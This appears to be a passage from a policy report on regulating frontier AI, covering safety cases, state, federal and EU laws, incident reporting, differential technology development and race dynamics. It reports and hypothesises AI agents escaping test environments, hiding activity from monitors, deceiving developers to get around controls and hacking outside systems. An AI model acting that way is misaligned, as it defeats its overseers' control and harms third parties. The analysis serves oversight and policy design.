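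A company must also show different things at each stage. Before training, there is no model to test, so the company's case has to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities and on the security of the place where it will be trained. Before staff use the finished model, the company can test it, but must also consider what its AI agents could do with access to internal code and passwords. Release adds the danger that outsiders will misuse the model at a scale the company can't test in advance.

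Reviews at these points can still come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment during research. A review before staff use would not have prevented that, because the model had not yet reached that stage. The company would have needed a safety case for the test itself, covering what the agents could reach if the isolation failed.

Safety cases would work well with numerical limits. In a scheme like Pachocki's, a company that reached the limit on loss would have to stop and make its safety case, and it could continue only if the case was good enough. Regulators then wouldn't need to find the exact number at which AI becomes dangerous. They would still have to decide what counts as enough evidence, and "understanding" a model is a much vaguer milestone than a loss of 0.70.

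They would also need somebody who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Anthropic's February report was in effect a safety case, arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, and that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that emerged after Anthropic had released the model, so no reviewer could have used it to decide whether to allow the release.

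## How strict are the laws and bills on frontier AI?

The law determines whether anyone outside a company can read or reject its safety case. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws aimed at frontier models, but the US Congress has not passed one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the newest proposals will probably have to reintroduce them.

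The mildest measures only require companies to describe their safety work. Others also require incident reports, outside audits or testing by officials. Stricter bills would require approval before release or limit how fast capabilities grow, and one would ban superintelligence.

### Publishing a safety plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan describing which capabilities they would consider catastrophically dangerous and how they would respond. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they must review the plan every year and publish any changes within 30 days. They must publish a report on each new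 frontier model, and they may not lie about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following the plan. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, so the public can't compare them with what companies publish. Such a comparison could be revealing, since the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed on how much AI might have sped up the company's research.

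Each company writes the plan that it then has to follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, Fortune reported. OpenAI denied it, and the two sides disagreed about what the framework's wording meant. The law may encourage vague promises, because a company that promises less is harder to catch breaking its plan. But publishing the plan at least let the watchdog compare the release with what OpenAI had promised.

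Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law will matter across the United States and abroad. New York has already followed California's example. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### Reporting incidents

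New York's law is stricter than California's about reporting incidents. The final version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

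Both states count four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

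New York Law Journal (2025) called the financial stakes modest. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so a victim can't sue under it.

The deadline also depends on the company noticing the problem. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and a company with poor monitoring will have less to report. Both states partly make up for this by letting the public report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert officials itself. California also protects employees who raise concerns, but New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

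### Outside audits

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law and also requires independent audits. Each year from 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor with no financial interest in them to check whether they are following their own frameworks. They must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. They must keep the audit report for as long as the model exists and five years afterwards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

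A company with a weak plan could pass this audit just by following that plan. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objects instead that audits under a similar federal bill could expose trade secrets. Redaction can keep those secrets out of published documents, but it doesn't limit what the auditor learns.

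Audits could also favour the largest companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer that had just reached $500 million, but 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Smaller developers are exempt, which protects start-ups, but the exemption would also apply to a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

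Federal bills would combine outside checks with a power to stop a model. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the act's forerunner the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

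Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act to leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and lets the government block dangerous ones, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the bill.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, is weaker. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would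 also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

A high bar would make it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons, but evidence that a disaster is imminent may arrive too late to prevent it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic told Politico the bill contained "sensible policies", but said after the criticism that it would rewrite part of the bill.

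### Testing by governments

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the power to test models themselves. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate and secure these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

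The Commission can now examine a model through a programming interface or its source code, or appoint experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, or 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

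The first serious test of the act may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in question, which would mean that the strictest frontier law in force doesn't apply to the stage where the worst known incident happened.

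Governments also need people who can do the testing. In the United States the work would fall mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It adds that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess.

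Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI. Such a body could write common tests for officials and auditors to use, so each regulator wouldn't have to invent its own. But developers could ignore its standards unless a law or contract made them binding.

### Approval before release

Under all the laws in force, a company can release a model first and answer for it later. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would instead require developers of advanced models to get a licence before each release and would have independent organisations evaluate the models. He argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and must not do so again.

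The White House has moved in the same direction without waiting for Congress. In early June, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was still sceptical of strict requirements at that time. The Commerce Department nevertheless used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Representative Ted Lieu called this an awkward use of the law in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing Schiff's licensing system as in effect formalising the administration's approach.

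A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois will require them to. But Congress has not written any of this vetting into law, so a president could relax it as quickly as this one introduced it.

Licensing would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Project Glasswing found thousands of software flaws with an unreleased model, and a regulator could allow similar limited use while it considered a wider release. Delay would also hurt newcomers more than established companies, which can keep selling their previous model while they wait. The cost of applying for a license would matter less, since anyone who can train a frontier model has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

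Like any limit on release, a licence does not restrict internal use, so a company waiting for approval could still use the model to help build its successor.

### Limits on growth, and a ban

The SAFE AI Act would cover that internal work. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside frontier AI companies and test models before the companies' own staff could use them, and again before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and they would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

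The draft is also the first of these bills to address pacing directly. CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on inputs to development, which could include compute. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The strictness of the bounds would depend on what CAISI accepted, and all the measures it could choose from have known weaknesses.

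Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, which reduces the danger but relies heavily on officials recognising an emergency. The delay would give CAISI the time it needs to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten it by funding that work before the main duties began.

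The draft's only Republican sponsor, Maloy, stresses that it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems are developing their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Officials would need that information to set a sensible limit, so the bill could be a first step towards one.

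The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that current systems already have some of the precursor traits. Supporters could reply that a ban has to apply before superintelligence exists, because afterwards it may be too late to enforce. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

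### One escape under each law

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an American developer with $10 billion in revenue discovers that its agents, which run on an unreleased model, have escaped from a test environment meant to measure hacking skill. They hid their activity from the company's monitors, found a password and reached the internet, but they did not break into anyone else's computers and no one was hurt.

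In California and New York, only the fourth kind of incident could apply, because there was no harm. The agents did deceive the company, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't cover a test of hacking. At least at first, the company itself must then decide whether the escape shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it doesn't.

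| Law | Must the company report the escape? | To whom, and by when | Does the law let anyone stop further training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on 4 March | No |
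| Illinois's SB 315 | Only if it counts as a critical safety incident | State emergency management agency and attorney general, by 9 a.m. on 4 March | No |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful, because the model is not on the market and did no serious harm | The Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | No, though the Commission could keep the model out of Europe |

An incident report in California or New York would include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. The public might never see a California report, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law. California officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

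The company would not have had to report to either state if the agents had reached the internet through an unsecured connection, without deceiving anyone, even if they had then done $50 million of damage to another company. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a report whenever a model gets out of a test environment without permission. Companies might then report many trivial escapes, but officials could learn from the pattern.

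None of the four laws would let officials stop the company from training the model further. Officials could sue, as California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but a lawsuit can take years. Export law controls who may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to stopping a company from training a model on its own computers in its home country.

The federal bills would change this to very different degrees. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended the model's development. The MONITOR Act's licence would let regulators block its release, but the company could keep using it internally. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could issue an emergency order if the model posed a serious and immediate danger. Anthropic's draft lists evasion of a developer's controls as a possible reason to block a model, but the government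 would also have to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. An escape that ended with a stolen password probably wouldn't meet that test. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, training the model might already have been illegal.

Even a strong power to stop a model is of little use if officials learn of the danger too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. New York's three-day deadline would have required a report during the attack only if OpenAI had noticed it within the first three days. California's 15-day deadline would have passed more than a week after the attack ended, even if OpenAI had noticed the attack at once.

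## Can the kinds and uses of AI be steered without a general slowdown?

Most of the federal bills would let officials block or slow a whole model, regardless of its intended use. Other proposals leave the overall pace of development alone and try to change which technologies arrive first, how independently AI systems act, or what people may use them for. These include incentives for AI that helps workers, but most of the rest aim to prevent disasters.

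### Putting protection first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many countries could use it to attack. He later conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability. The two ideas are compatible because people could still choose the order in which they develop those capabilities.

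Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments, companies and philanthropists. They contrast technologies that increase risk with those that reduce it, and think the approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, renamed the principle and allowed for halting a risky technology as well as delaying it.

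In a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, co-author Sandberg describes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, like the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the source, as a vaccine does with a virus. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does for coal. Sandberg adds that military officers resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros, so inventing a protective technology doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

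*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* warns that countries may struggle to coordinate well enough to delay dangerous technologies. Speeding up protective technologies takes less agreement. Suppose ten funders consider a project, and each independently has a 10% chance of paying for it. The chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same arithmetic makes a dangerous project hard to stop, because all ten funders must refuse.

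Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defensive and decentralised. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure computers. Buterin distrusts any central authority that decides which technologies are too dangerous, so he prefers protection that people can adopt for themselves. An air filter, for example, works against both natural and engineered germs without giving anyone power over others.

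The two aims can conflict. If a company publishes a model's weights, a small hospital can use the model to check its software for flaws, but a criminal can use it to look for a way in. Buterin also doubts that defences will be ready if superintelligence arrives soon. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested making people liable for harm done by their AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, which would be a general slowdown.

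### New encryption before the old kind fails

Sandberg's clearest example of the principle is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers to propose replacements and invited everyone to attack them. It accepted 69 complete proposals. One, SIKE, survived three rounds of evaluation before two Belgian researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first three standards from this process in August 2024.

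The new standards proved useful sooner than most people expected, and against a different threat. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards, which use different mathematics. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to the new methods faster.

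Most of the protection still depends on people moving away from the old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own moves in several years' time, but now aim for the first half of 2027. Even after they move, anyone who has already intercepted and stored messages under the old encryption could read them if that encryption fails.

The programme had advantages that AI policy usually lacks. Everyone agreed on the danger, the replacement addressed it directly, and anyone could test a proposal by trying to break it. Sandberg thinks steering is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are indirect and mixed. Even experts misjudge specialised work. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used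 it to help develop the stealth bomber.

### AI that predicts instead of acting

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a substitute for AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

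Suppose someone asks how likely a new drug is to damage a patient's liver. The system considers three theories of how the drug works:

| Theory | Chance that it is true | Chance of liver damage if it is true | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 12% |

The contributions add up to a 16% chance of damage. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the chance at 2%, leaving out most of the risk.

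Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to build AI systems without goals because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources. A system that only predicts should have no such reason, though nobody has shown this for a system far more capable than people.

Aguirre, whose case for hard limits rests on caps on computing, would also regulate AI systems more strictly the more of three traits they have: high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the greatest danger comes from combining all three. Programs that beat people at Go or drone racing, which he calls narrow AI, lack generality. Under his proposal, developers of systems strong in all three traits would be liable for harm even if they had taken care.

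Steering development away from agents is difficult because customers pay for them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because waiting for a person to carry out the advice is slow. He has largely been proved right. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI feats includes moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. If the AI had only answered questions, engineers would have had to make all the changes themselves.

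A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. In 2024 Aguirre gave a 90% chance that combining existing techniques, including programs of this kind, would bring AI's ability to pursue goals to a high human level, and a 5% chance that new techniques would be needed.

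Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would partly solve the commercial problem. Customers would keep their agents, but Scientist AI would first estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. If the guardrail wrongly stopped one safe action in 1,000, a job of 5,000 actions would be interrupted needlessly about five times, which many customers might accept. But the guardrail would have to foresee consequences about as well as the agent did, or a very capable agent could do harm that the guardrail failed to predict.

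Someone has to choose to convert a predictor into an agent, so a law could forbid that step or require a license for it. Such a law would help prevent accidents, but it would do much less to stop a thief who had copied the model or a company that made the change in secret.

### The reported pause on cryptography research

A limit on one field of research leaves the rest of AI development free to continue. On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough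 computing power. It also reports that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who distinguishes caution about publishing discoveries from slowing discovery. Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

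This argument is strong if rivals would make the discoveries themselves, but weaker if they would steal them. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal them, in which case American research could lead to an earlier Chinese attack. A pause would be most useful before organisations have switched to the new encryption. But it could slow the testing of that encryption, since SIKE's weakness was found only because people kept attacking it.

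If the reports are right, the NSA made a request and the companies decided how far to comply. They had reason to take the request seriously, since VandeHei says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. A government can therefore restrict a field of research without a public rule if the few companies involved need its goodwill. The public then can't tell what the limit is or whether the companies are keeping to it.

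### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

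The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

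The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for any supplier that wants to limit how its AI is used. To enforce a limit, the supplier needs some control over the model after delivery, and the customer can call that control a threat. Without that control, the supplier may not know what the customer is doing. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed children at a school in Minab, Iran, The Next Web reported.

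A supplier can still refuse to sell, but the military can then buy from a competitor. Congress could forbid the same uses by law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought and would not depend on a company's control over the software.

### Two school districts

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

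Neither district needed an AI company's agreement. An institution can restrict a technology in the places it runs, even if it has no influence over the technology's development. But a school can't see which chatbot a student opens at home, so the bans will probably change classwork more than homework.

The evidence better supports a narrower rule. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The same chatbot can do both, so a district could buy a version that explains a problem but won't write the essay, although students could get around this at home too.

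Local bans can also help people learn about a technology while it is still easy to reverse course, but only if someone studies the bans' effects. New York's ban doesn't cover high schools, so researchers could compare how students fare as they move from one set of rules to the other.

### Where protection and danger come apart

Steering works best when people can improve protection against a threat without making the threat worse. Cleaner indoor air makes an engineered virus less likely to spread but doesn't help anyone make one. Similarly, adopting NIST's new encryption doesn't help anyone break the old kind.

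Finding software flaws is harder to separate from exploiting them. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and drafted patches for them. Without the patches, a list of those flaws would be a guide for attackers. Genewein and colleagues also point out that cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use much more of it.

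Policy can still control who gets the ability first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Suppose defenders receive a model 90 days before attackers have anything as good, and find a flaw on the first day. If the number of unpatched computers halves every 30 days, one in eight will still be exposed when the attackers catch up. If it halves every 15 days, one in 64 will be exposed, the same as if the head start were doubled to 180 days.

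Safety research has a similar problem when it makes AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI from human preferences, partly to make its goals match what people wanted. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped make ChatGPT popular, which drew more money into AI.

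Such work reduces risk only if it saves safety researchers more time than they lose because dangerous systems arrive sooner. A method that saves them six months but brings those systems eight months closer leaves them with two months less. Nobody can measure either effect well, and a method's sponsors have an incentive to overestimate the time it saves.

AI can even fall on both sides of the division. Sandberg notes the argument that a safe superintelligence could protect people from dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology, which would be a reason to develop it sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that safety research probably has diminishing returns, so after a long enough delay, another year could add more danger from other technologies than that year's research would remove.

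Funders can ask whether a company that cared only about sales would pay for the work anyway. Such a company would pay to make models follow instructions, so public money for that adds little protection and may speed up capability. It would have much less reason to pay for ways to let outsiders verify what a data centre's chips are doing. Sandberg observes that it is often a good sign when a protective technology is unglamorous, because neglected work is easier to speed up. The question is an imperfect guide, since even a test for dangerous abilities can show developers how to improve them.

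## Can limits hold when companies and countries compete?

A company that slows down to do safety work gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). They expect less careful people to take their place if they stop. Game theory explains how companies can end up in such a race even if they all prefer a slower one.

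### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pace or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paced. Promising to pace doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

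Now suppose an inspector catches a company that races with probability p, and being caught costs it F. Racing then costs pF on average. Since racing was better by exactly 1 whatever the other company did, both will pace once:

pF > 1

The penalty F must be more than 2 if the inspector catches half of all violations, and more than 10 if it catches one in ten. False accusations make the penalty less effective because they also punish companies that pace. If the inspector catches a violation with probability p and accuses an honest company with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With p at 50% and q at 30%, the penalty must be more than 5.

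The penalty could also come from the other company. Suppose the companies play repeatedly, and each paces until the other races, then races from then on. A company that races first gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so pacing is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one-third. Recursive self-improvement could undermine this kind of deterrence, because a company that expected one burst of progress to put it permanently ahead would have little reason to fear retaliation.

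Rewards for caution can have the same effect as penalties. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that takes the lead to set an example also draws others into a faster race to superintelligence. Easier recruitment may well be enough to spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research, but it seems much too small a reward for giving up the lead in a company's main product.

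### More rivals, and better-informed ones

The two-company game treats racing as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead lets each team choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill, which varies randomly between 0 and a maximum, μ, minus s. The fastest team builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't mind who wins safely and 1 if they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

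If there are n teams and none knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, they all choose the same level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

s = μ / (n × e)

With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. Halving e, the teams' dislike of one another, would cut the five-team risk to 20%.

Knowledge about skill generally makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster with the same values of μ and e.

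| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is unskilled cuts more precautions to compensate. If everyone's skill is public, the second-best team will give up all safety to win, since it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The leader can then keep only as much safety as its lead allows, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

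The model assumes one race with one winner, so it exaggerates the incentive to cut corners in a market where several companies can succeed. But it suggests a danger in publishing capability measures such as the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic recently released. Companies need common measures to agree on a limit, but until they agree, a company that is behind can use the same figures to work out how much caution it would have to give up to catch up. Outside evaluators could reduce this danger if they confirmed that a company had kept its promises but did not reveal how capable its models are.

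### What companies have done alone

OpenAI has paused training twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes to the break-in at Hugging Face. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered all training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI says the second pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

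Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision when it organised a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. The game predicts this kind of retreat, because Anthropic faced no penalty except criticism for withdrawing the promise, and keeping it would have put the company at a greater disadvantage as competition increased.

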